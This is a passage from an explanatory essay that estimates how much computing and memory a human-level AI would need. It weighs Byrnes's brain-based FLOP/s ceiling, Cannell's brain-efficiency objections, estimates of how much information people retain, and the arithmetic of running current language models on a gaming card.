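Games consoles are a real example. The Super Nintendo (SNES), released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer writing an emulator, a program that imitates the console, wanted to reproduce it perfectly and struggled to make the emulator keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times the console's speed. Less faithful emulators had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. They needed patches for particular games and didn't always get every pixel right, but they were obviously running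 the same games. Another program simulated every transistor in very old games, and in 2011 the fastest computers available could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed this way.

By analogy with SNES emulators, Byrnes would cut the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for a program that uses the brain's learning algorithms directly, without imitating neurons. He offers this number "without justification". The gap between the perfect and the good-enough emulators was a factor of about 120, but its similarity to his number is a coincidence and is not evidence about brains. Even the good-enough emulators needed about eight times the clock speed of the original console.

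In the calculator example, the laptop saves a lot of computing because it has a circuit for multiplying, so one instruction replaces thousands of simulated parts. Whether a similar saving is possible for the brain depends on what its neurons are doing. Byrnes guesses that a future program could treat a minicolumn, a tightly connected group of about 100 neurons in the cortex, as one functional unit instead of simulating each neuron. Similarly, if the brain represents a thing by a random scattering of active neurons, a program could give that thing a serial number. But the brain's algorithm may consist mostly of adding up large numbers of weighted signals, as an artificial neural network does. In that case, one FLOP per spike already implements the algorithm directly, and a program could save little more computing.

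Byrnes's ceiling of 1e14 FLOP/s doesn't strictly depend on this discount. It is the top of his range before the discount, 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which assumes one FLOP per spike. Dividing by 100 would lower the range to 1e11 to 1e12. The discount works as a safety margin, because if each spike really needs 100 FLOP, a hundredfold saving elsewhere brings the total back within 1e14. For synapses, at least, the ceiling would be too low by a factor of 100 only if the one-FLOP assumption and the discount were both badly wrong.

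Byrnes expects smaller savings from leaving out abilities that an AI scientist doesn't need, such as smell, which might halve the total. Humans have evolved very little since science began, so a design better suited to science may save more, though this is uncertain. Some of the brain may also exist only because neurons are slow. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which has about half the brain's neurons, exists to cope with slow signals. But he doesn't expect better designs to beat the brain by orders of magnitude in general. When he reads theories of other ways intelligence might work, he usually concludes that the brain already does the same thing or something better.

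### How confident Byrnes is

The RTX 4090's 8.3e13 FLOP/s is close to the 1e14 ceiling. Byrnes gives 75% odds that one gaming PC with this card, a high-end model in January 2023, is enough for human-level AI at human speed. He gives 85% odds that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough for at least a fifth of human speed. These odds also depend on his estimate that the information an adult brain stores would fit in the card's memory. He later raised that estimate tenfold but kept the odds.

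Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected that an AI on a par with humans would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated, according to the median of 108 forecasts. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's ceiling. Byrnes speculates that they assumed progress would come from larger machines and that no important new algorithms would appear.

Byrnes also lists ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, and will compensate with larger machines. The next possibility is a problem that he or everyone else has failed to think of. He may also be confused about memory, so that an AI would need 10 to 100 terabytes. Finally, researchers might find an algorithm that works but contains many useless parts. For example, they first combined attention, a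 method that lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input, with many components that turned out to be unnecessary. Byrnes gives this last possibility little weight because he expects someone to remove the useless parts within three years.

So his forecast depends on an algorithm that nobody had when he wrote it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes still expected researchers to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, far more powerful than language models. An estimate based on the brain can suggest that such an algorithm would run on a gaming card, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it.

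### A 286 chip and a home computer from 1995

Some AI researchers have suggested that much slower machines would be enough. In a 2021 conversation, Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, how far better algorithms could go on existing hardware. Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence wrote the program, "you can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982. He added that it might have worse fine motor control. He expected less of human programmers, but thought their progress might eventually level off at AGI "on a home computer from 1995". He did not know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

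Byrnes knew of no written justification for these claims. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky argued that biology is a poor guide to how much computation an AI needs. He compared computation to energy use. We know in detail how people and computers use energy, and the two processes are so different that nobody would estimate one from the other. He thinks anyone who understood how general intelligence works would see that the same is true of computation. This is a reason to distrust brain-based estimates, but it doesn't favour a small number over a large one.

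One objection to the 286 is that it is too slow to see. Byrnes finds this plausible, because a vision program has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Suppose the program does nine multiplications and nine additions for each pixel of a small 320-by-240 image. On a 286 running at 12.5 megahertz, a multiplication takes about 13 clock cycles and an addition about seven, so

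76,800 pixels × 180 cycles ÷ 12.5 million cycles per second ≈ 1.1 seconds per image

A ball thrown from across a room would land before the program had compared two images. Matching the retina would be harder still. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that it would take a billion calculations a second, based on ten images a second, a million points per image and about 100 instructions per point. That is at least 80 times what this 286 could execute. A typical home computer of 1995, at about 100 million cycles a second, would also fall short.

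But a program needn't examine every pixel. If it checks one in sixteen, the time falls from 1.1 seconds to 0.07, and once it has found the ball, it only needs to search nearby. General intelligence also doesn't require sight, as blind people show. So the vision objection rules out a machine that sees as a person does, but not one that reasons in text.

Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, enough for the plain text of about thirty books, and home computers in 1995 usually had no more than that. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a person's knowledge to fit in 16 megabytes, and that a 286 is too slow to work out the rest as needed.

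In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". The Cray-1, one of the fastest machines of 1977, reached about 1.6e8 FLOP/s, around 500,000 times less than the RTX 4090. McCarthy offered no calculation. He believed that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match people at a task, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. For example, chess players divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. Chess programs lacked this ability and made up for it with more computation, many millions of times more in the case of IBM's Deep Blue.

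McCarthy blamed the same missing ability for the weakness of Go programs. Less than a decade later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by combining search with neural networks trained on millions of positions. Its programmers did not have to write out the method McCarthy had in mind. AlphaGo used a lot of computing, which is consistent with his view that an efficient method was missing, but does not show that such a method exists or that a 1977 computer could run it.

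### Chess, crows and what evolution optimised

Christiano made a more modest suggestion in 2018, which Byrnes quotes. He finds it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would easily outdo people at both. He draws a comparison with chess, which people once thought used all of a person's intelligence, but "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain" can beat any human at it. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but says it isn't clear how much better.

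Byrnes checked the chess claim by comparing sizes. He guesses that a program in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero can play superhuman chess with a network of under 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. So the network is much smaller, but it doesn't necessarily do less arithmetic. It uses most of its parameters again at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes

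5e7 × 64 × 2 = 6.4e9 FLOP

and the program evaluates many positions before it moves. At one spike per synapse per second and one FLOP per spike, a bee's brain needs only 1e9 FLOP/s. The example shows that a task people find very hard can need little stored knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the task needs little computing.

Yudkowsky doubts the idea of a specialised crow, even though his estimates are far lower than Christiano's. He told Ngo that he had trouble picturing a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence becoming a superhuman scientist through specialisation. He thinks science requires discarding old generalisations and inventing new ways to represent a question, in areas with too little data to train on.

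There is also an evolutionary reason to expect reasoning to need little computing. According to Moravec's paradox, formal reasoning is easy for machines, but perception and movement are hard. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. Moravec attributed this difference to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but very little time to improve abstract thought.

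Erdil thinks age alone doesn't explain the pattern. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. A skill should be hard to match only if it is old and getting better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Communicating well did little for an animal whose companions were bad at it, so evolution did little to improve the skill until human culture began to develop quickly. Erdil adds that people judge difficulty by comparing themselves with one another, so a skill that evolution has already refined in everyone looks easier than it is. For example, some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's.

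If this is right, a machine may need about as much computing as the brain to see and move as well as a person, but far less to do mathematics or science. Erdil doesn't claim this, but does predict that AI will take over mathematics, the abstract side of research and software engineering early, and surgery and plumbing late. GPT-5.2's perfect score on the AIME fits this order, though its poor result on a contest for third and fourth graders shows that some reasoning is still hard for machines. Erdil also says that AI might take over a job early because it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. A system that succeeds for that reason may still take a lot of computing to run.

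Critics question whether the paradox is real, because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss such tasks because they are too simple to be interesting or too hard to make progress on. The tasks they do discuss are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, which makes the two kinds of difficulty seem opposed. Critics also point out that the early reasoning programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which may depend on the older parts of the brain. Moravec himself wrote in 1988 that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it.

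This last point is the stronger objection to low estimates of the computing needed to run a human-level model. The bias in which tasks researchers discuss weakens the paradox as a forecast, but the brain could still be inefficient at recently acquired skills, as it clearly is at long multiplication. If scientific reasoning uses all of the brain's machinery for seeing and moving, however, a machine scientist might need that machinery too, and most of the saving in computing would disappear.

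### The case that the brain is already efficient

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the limits physics sets for a machine of its kind. Part of his argument concerns energy. Signals lose energy over every nanometre of ordinary wire or nerve fibre, and Cannell calculates that the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt to carry them reliably, or 0.1 watts if it tolerates more errors. A synapse that multiplies by letting charged particles across a membrane needs about 100,000 particles for eight-bit precision, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts and concludes that this is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

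He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. Running the same circuits a million times faster would take around 10 megawatts and make the brain hotter than the surface of the sun. A brain a tenth as wide using the same power would also overheat, reaching about 1,180 kelvin.

These are limits on the energy needed for each operation, while Byrnes's discounts concern how many operations a task needs. Simulating a calculator chip transistor by transistor would be a wasteful way to do arithmetic, even if the transistors were perfectly efficient. Cannell also takes the layout of the brain's wiring as given in his energy figures, and he says that whether the layout is efficient is a separate question about circuits. Byrnes doesn't think energy matters much here. If a computer needed 1,000 times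 the brain's 20 watts, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which is less than his local minimum wage.

Cannell's evidence about circuits bears more directly on Byrnes's estimate. People can recognise a complex image in 0.1 to 1 second, which leaves time for only about 10 to 100 steps in a row, since each takes about 10 milliseconds. Artificial networks trained on natural images also learn features like those in the first stage of the visual cortex, which suggests that these features are a good solution. But a few steps in a row can still require a huge amount of computing if billions of cells take part in each. Most of the evidence also comes from vision, where the evolutionary argument implies that the brain should be efficient. Cannell limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution. For newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers, he says there is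 quite a strong case that the brain's circuits are inefficient. He doesn't assess the methods people use to discover new physics.

His analysis has critics too, including a writer called DaemonicSigil, to whom he replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

### Sparse activity on dense hardware

Cannell also has a more practical objection. In comments on Byrnes's estimate, he accepted the figure of 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, but denied that a card capable of 1e14 FLOP/s could process them. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, in which nearly every entry matters. The brain's activity is sparse, because most pairs of neurons have no connection and most synapses are silent at any moment. To run such a network as a dense grid, the card has to fill the gaps with zeros and do the arithmetic on them too. Cannell estimates that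 this would mean 1e15 connections, mostly zeros, updated 100 times a second:

1e15 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s

Memory bandwidth is another obstacle. A single brain model uses each connection strength only once per fetch, so the card must fetch about one byte per FLOP, or 1e14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 1e12 bytes a second, so the model would need 100 cards.

Byrnes's reply to the engineer, who made a similar calculation, would also apply here. He said the calculation assumes that the best program has a virtual neuron for each real one, which he finds unlikely. He expects a program that runs the brain's algorithm to look quite different, for the reasons behind his factor of 100. He didn't need that factor for his 1e14 ceiling, but he does need it to fit the program on a real card. If it doesn't hold, and a program has to copy the brain's network connection by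 connection, one gaming card is too small by a factor of about 100 to 1,000.

Cannell doubts that a program could be more compact than the brain without needing more computation. He gives the example of a three-dimensional scene, which can be stored in a small neural network or a large lookup table. The network is very compact but has to use all its parameters to compute a single point. The table takes up more space but finds the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses so many synapses because they reduce the computing it has to do, and a compressed version would need much more computation.

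Byrnes answered by comparing the brain to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex does similar work and that one thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, that part of it uses 3e12 FLOP per thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3e11 FLOP to predict one token and learn from it, a tenth as much. If the brain's size saved computation, the brain should have needed less than GPT-3.

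The comparison depends on uncertain assumptions. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters need about 1e12 FLOP per token, which reduces its advantage over the brain to a factor of about three. Cannell used 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain and found that the two needed roughly the same amount of computing, given the uncertainties. It is also doubtful that predicting one token achieves as much as a human thought. Byrnes lowered his odds slightly after reading Cannell's criticisms of a draft.

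The table lists possible reductions in the estimate of computing needed, along with Cannell's correction, which raises the estimate. Multiplying all the reductions together would overstate their combined effect, because a program that implements the brain's algorithm directly might already include some of the others.

| Change to the estimate | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1e14 synapses instead of 1e15 | Up to 10 times lower | Fairly good: the higher count has weak sources |
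| 0.1 spikes a second instead of 1 | Up to 10 times lower | Moderate: energy limits favour a low rate, but direct recordings are higher |
| 1 FLOP per spike instead of 100 | Up to 100 times lower | Weak: a model of one cell type, which may leave out much of what dendrites do |
| Running the algorithm without simulating neurons | Perhaps 100 times lower | Analogies with calculators and consoles; nobody knows the brain's algorithm |
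| Leaving out smell and similar abilities | About 2 times lower | Byrnes's guess |
| A design better suited to science | Unknown | The evolutionary argument, and the brain's inefficiency at arithmetic |
| Running sparse activity on a graphics card | 100 to 1,000 times higher | Good if the program copies the brain's connections; otherwise it may not apply |

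## How much information does a human world model hold?

The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. A human-level program would fit on the card only if its knowledge took up less than that, or if it could keep most of that knowledge in a slower part of the computer. Published estimates of how much information a brain holds range from about a megabyte to tens of terabytes, a factor of more than ten million.

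Much of the spread in estimates comes from counting different things. Some researchers estimate the brain's storage capacity, the number of bits its parts could hold if each could take any of its possible values. This capacity, like a memory card's, is the same however much is stored. Others estimate learned content, the number of bits a person has taken in and kept.

### What synapses could store

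Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories by changing the strengths of its synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. They used size as a stand-in for strength, because bigger synapses have stronger effects. In electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories of facts, they looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre made on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have the same history of signals, so if experience sets their size, they should match, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

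They matched closely. The volumes typically varied by only about 8% around the pair's average, while the largest in the sample was 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time:

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse

1e14 synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7e14 bits ≈ 59 terabytes

The precision figure comes from only 17 pairs in three animals. A later study of several mammals, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used a different method and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, which would be 24 to 43 terabytes for a human brain. That agrees well with the earlier estimate, given how rough the synapse count is.

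It is harder to say how much of this information a brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting states gives the information available to an observer who can inspect every synapse directly. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, which may recover much less. But counting only synaptic strengths leaves out the information stored in where a brain grows new synapses. Choosing one partner from 1,000 candidates would record about ten bits, twice as much as the synapse's size does.

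Long-term memories may not be stored in synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, suspects that neurons store them in patterns of gene activity, and lists facts that are hard to explain on the usual view that synapses store them. The hippocampus replaces most of its dendritic spines every two weeks. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, though the synapses involved disassemble during the process. Cook's proposal is speculative, but if something like it is right, a count of synapses is a rough measure of the size of the hardware and not a strict upper limit on memory.

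### What people take in and keep

Psychologists can get at learned content by testing people. The psychologist Thomas Landauer did this in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). In one task, people read some text, and a later test measured how much the reading had helped them to guess missing words. The improvement came to roughly one bit for each second of reading. Tests with pictures gave about two. At two bits a second, 16 hours a day for 70 years,

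2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9e9 bits

People also forget. Landauer allowed for this, compared several methods, and arrived at about 1e9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

In *Humans Store about 1.5 Megabytes of Information during Language Acquisition* (2019), Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi looked only at language. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and estimated about 300 bits for the meaning of each, or 12 million bits in total. The sounds of the words add about 400,000 bits, and syntax adds fewer than 1,000. The vocabulary figure is reasonable, since *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a count of about 42,000 words for a 20-year-old American.

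But 300 bits are only enough to distinguish one word's meaning from the others. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index entry that points to content in the listener's head. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The word is enough for a listener who already knows what cars look like, and most of that knowledge is part of the world model but isn't counted in the 1.5 megabytes.

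A larger estimate comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, who worked out how fast people can turn information into action. One of their examples is a typist copying a handwritten page. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

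The estimate of a typist's information rate leaves out small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys, because these don't change the text. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister restates this rate by saying that in any one second, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters.

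Slow finger movements don't seem to be the cause. In 2023, a competitor looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second, before making any moves. Memory contests give similar rates. The record holder for memorising binary digits got 1,467 right after five minutes of study, or 4.9 bits a second, and a champion at memorising a shuffled deck of cards reached about 18 bits a second.

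Over a century without sleep, ten bits a second adds up to

10 × 3.2e9 seconds = 3.2e10 bits ≈ 4 gigabytes

Zheng and Meister describe this as learning as fast as a champion at memorizing cards. At the champion's measured rate, the total would be 7 gigabytes, but nobody learns that fast for even a day, and the contests test memory after minutes rather than decades. Landauer's lower figure is probably closer to how much people retain of what they pay attention to.

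### The dispute over ten bits a second

The measured rate varies widely. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about five to 20 bits a second across the studies, but Zheng and Meister's table also lists 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. At 50 bits a second, the total over a century would be 20 gigabytes.

A more serious objection is that the tasks leave out most of what a nervous system does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how quickly a person determines which of a task's possible outcomes will happen. Much of the complexity of behaviour may instead lie in the build of the body, lower-level control by the nervous system and feedback from the senses. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals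 people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025), which he wrote with Andrew Pruszynski, criticises the figure for omitting unconscious perception and motor control. For conscious tasks and memories, though, Sauerbrei told the newspaper that he found the argument "pretty airtight".

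For the size of a world model, a high rate of unconscious processing matters only if it leaves something behind. Someone who trips uses a lot of information in half a second to stay upright, and keeps almost none of it. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious experience teaches the brain very little. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. Even if it had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only

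log₂ (180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits

They say the same of other regularities in natural images, such as the mix of colours, because these are much the same across the visual field and the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each spot. According to Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister accepts that people might learn much more than this unconsciously, but says he knows of no case where anyone has shown it.

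The kittens are weak evidence about people, because the calculation covers one simple statistic. A person also knows how wet cloth hangs and how a friend walks, and would struggle to put either into words. Nobody has counted the bits in that kind of knowledge, and keeping even a very small fraction of what the senses deliver would change the total. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about 1e7 bits a second. A brain that kept one in every 40,000 of those bits, or about 250 a second, would accumulate 100 gigabytes in a century. It can't keep them all, because 1e7 bits a second would fill all 59 terabytes of synaptic capacity in a year and a half. The range between those two rates is wide, so the 4 gigabytes can't be treated as an upper limit on everything a person knows.

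### From a language model to a brain

Byrnes took a different route in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starting with GPT-3. At four bytes for each of its 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 takes up 700 gigabytes. Byrnes guessed that compression could reduce this to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that the result would still hold 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, celebrities, insects and the other things people write about. He also guessed that about 10% of the cortex mainly stores knowledge of this kind:

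100 GB ÷ 100 = 1 GB for that tenth of the cortex

1 GB ÷ 0.1 = 10 GB for the whole cortex

Ten gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, Byrnes noted that someone who stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seemed, if anything, too high.

Researchers have since measured how much language models can store, which helps with the first guess. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), trained models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained. A model stored about two bits per parameter when it was trained on each fact about 1,000 times, and about one bit when it was trained on each fact 100 times. John Morris and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can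 predict them only by memorising them. Their models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At those rates GPT-3 could hold 44 to 79 gigabytes, a little less than Byrnes assumed, and the estimate for the brain falls to between 4 and 8 gigabytes. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could hold 400 to 720 gigabytes. These figures are again capacities, so a model that has seen most of its facts only a few times will hold less, and part of what it holds may be useless.

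The factor of 100 is still a guess, and most of the argument depends on it. One of Byrnes's readers objected that he assumes the answer by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already contains everything human-level language requires, when nobody knows how much that is. Cannell also found the factor implausible, since people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people's advantage is in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes to the way they learn rather than to a larger store of facts. That distinction is reasonable, but some of the skill of working things out could be stored knowledge, as Byrnes partly accepts.

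Scaling up from a tenth of the cortex to all of it is also risky, because the rest handles things like sight, sound and movement. Byrnes argued that programs already did at least a decent job of recognising speech, outlining objects in images and controlling robots, and that each would compress to under a gigabyte. He asked what brains would contain if they held hundreds of gigabytes. But a decent program isn't as good as a person, and the missing skill might require most of the information.

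### The man who memorised books

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper bound from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek. Peek was an American savant who was said to have memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, as well as telephone directories. Zarncke assumed a megabyte per book, or 9 gigabytes for all the books. Byrnes estimated that 3 gigabytes would be enough if Peek's brain stored a short code for each word instead of spelling it out.

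The evidence that Peek memorised thousands of books is thin. Byrnes says only that he "supposedly" memorised 9,000, or perhaps 12,000. Zarncke mentions tests that found more than 95% recall, but doesn't say who ran them or how many books they covered. To confirm the claim, someone would have to check Peek's recall of random pages from a large sample of the books, since testing a few favourites wouldn't show that he knew thousands.

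Other stories of extraordinary memory have not held up well. Zheng and Meister describe a 1970 report of a woman who studied two patterns of random dots on different days and combined them in her mind to see a shape in depth. She had two minutes to study each pattern of 10,000 dots, which comes to nearly 100 bits a second. They know of no later experiment that supports the report. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. He doesn't get every building right, but even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about four bits a second.

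Even if the story about Peek is true, it doesn't require 100 gigabytes. At the one bit per character that Zheng and Meister use for English, 9,000 books of a million characters each contain 9e9 bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Someone who read for eight hours a day over 50 years would have to store 17 bits a second, about the rate of the card champion. That would be astonishing, but the total fits within the old ceiling and even within Zheng and Meister's 4 gigabytes. Byrnes went higher because he couldn't rule out less efficient storage, so the change is better described as wider uncertainty than as a new measurement. Telephone numbers compress badly, and Peek might have remembered what each page looked like.

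The amount of text a person has memorized verbatim is also a poor guide to the size of their world model, since a human-level scientist doesn't need to memorize a telephone directory. Zarncke had the impression that Peek drew few connections between the things he had read, and was more like a database than a person with an integrated picture of the world.

| Source of the estimate | Bits | Bytes | What it counts |
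|---|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.2e7 | 1.5 MB | Content: the words and grammar of one language |
| Landauer | 1e9 | 125 MB | Content: what a person has learned and not forgotten, judging by memory tests |
| Zheng and Meister | 3.2e10 | 4 GB | Content: the most a person could take in at 10 bits a second in 100 years |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 8e10 | 10 GB | Content: a ceiling for the whole brain, scaled from GPT-3 |
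| Byrnes, 2024 | 8e11 | 100 GB | Content: the same, with room for savants |
| GPT-3, at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.5e11 to 6.3e11 | 44 to 79 GB | Capacity: the most a model of that size could memorise |
| *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* | 1.9e14 to 3.4e14 | 24 to 43 TB | Capacity: distinguishable synapse sizes |
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7e14 | 59 TB | Capacity: 26 distinguishable synapse sizes |

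If a neural network could store a person's knowledge at two bits per parameter, it would need 500 million parameters by Landauer's figure, 16 billion by Zheng and Meister's, and 400 billion by Byrnes's later upper limit.

If a person's whole memory takes up 10 gigabytes, it fits on an RTX 4090 gaming card, which could read through all of it 100 times a second. At the later ceiling of 100 gigabytes, the program would have to keep most of it in the PC's main memory or on a disk. Byrnes thinks a program could work with a small part of its knowledge at a time, because people seem to. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched all its memories several times a second, it would have found the drawing without the hint. So most memories are probably dormant at any moment. This makes 100 gigabytes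 less of a problem, provided that the program can identify which part to fetch.

### Compact storage can cost computing

Cannell agrees that the brain probably holds far less than 1e14 bytes of information. He denies that a small computer is therefore enough, because he thinks a circuit that is efficient to run is never also compact. In his example of the three-dimensional scene, computing each point with a compact network takes work proportional to the network's size, while looking it up in a table takes work that grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, or not at all. He believes the brain's language areas do mostly the same computation as a language model, but with a larger circuit that uses less of itself at a time.

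Landauer speculated in 1986 that people retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than they need to store their memories.

Byrnes's comparison of the brain with GPT-3 is too uncertain to settle the matter, but his example of the visual cortex is a better answer to Cannell and shows that Cannell's "never" is too strong. An image-recognition program can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere in the picture. The visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling its own part of the scene, and Byrnes thinks each has to learn to detect edges separately. That takes a huge number of synapses to hold very little information. A program does the same amount of arithmetic whether it stores one copy of the detector or 100,000, since either way it has to run the detector at every place in the picture.

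The AI-chip engineer who disputed Byrnes's FLOP/s estimate also pointed out that processors working in parallel each need their own copy of the program nearby, so storing a single copy saves disk space but only some of the working memory. The visual cortex is also only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes has no equally tidy explanation for the rest. He suggests that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. A chip could store the fact once and fetch it 1,000 times, which would take less space but more memory traffic.

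Byrnes also disputes that language models and the brain's language areas work in the same way. He imagines scientists who have invented only fully connected networks and compare them with a visual cortex that reuses its detectors. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that they had the right design. The similarities between brains and language models could be misleading in the same way. If the brain uses a different algorithm, we can infer little about how hard it is to compress a person's knowledge from how hard it is to compress a language model's kind of knowledge.

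The gap between tens of terabytes of capacity and a few gigabytes of content makes it likely that a much shorter description of a person's knowledge exists, but a computer might not be able to think with that description at human speed. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but a computer would take impractically long to work out the opening move from the rules alone. Strong players and programs avoid that computation by using a large store of learned patterns. A world model compressed to its shortest form might be just as slow to use, and a useful one would restore some of the bits that compression removed.

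Even if a human world model takes few bits to store, someone would still have to find a way to obtain them. The 4 gigabytes are an estimate of what passes through a person's attention, and the brain, with whatever evolution built into it, turns that information into knowledge of the world. A computer given the same 4 gigabytes would still have to do the learning. Copying the result out of an adult's brain would require knowing which synapses hold knowledge, which are duplicates and which are noise, and no one can yet tell. Even for artificial networks, where every parameter can be inspected, Byrnes notes that engineers usually get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training the small one directly, perhaps because learning needs spare capacity. In that case, anyone who wants the compact model first needs enough computing to train the large one.

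## What do today's AI systems show about how much computing is enough?

Language models now do some kinds of mental work at an expert level. When a developer publishes a model's size, anyone can work out roughly how much arithmetic it does. We can use this to check the low estimates without counting synapses, though only for the tasks these models can do.

### Two FLOP per parameter

The two FLOP that a trained model spends on each active parameter per token are a multiplication, by a number from an earlier step, and an addition to a running total. So

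FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. At 50 tokens a second it needs

2 × 2.7e10 × 50 = 2.7e12 FLOP/s

This is about 370 times below Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s and 37 times below Byrnes's ceiling of 1e14. It is only 3% of what an RTX 4090 can do. The model's compressed weights take up 17 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. But the card has to read all the weights for each token, and at 1e12 bytes a second it can do that at most 59 times a second.

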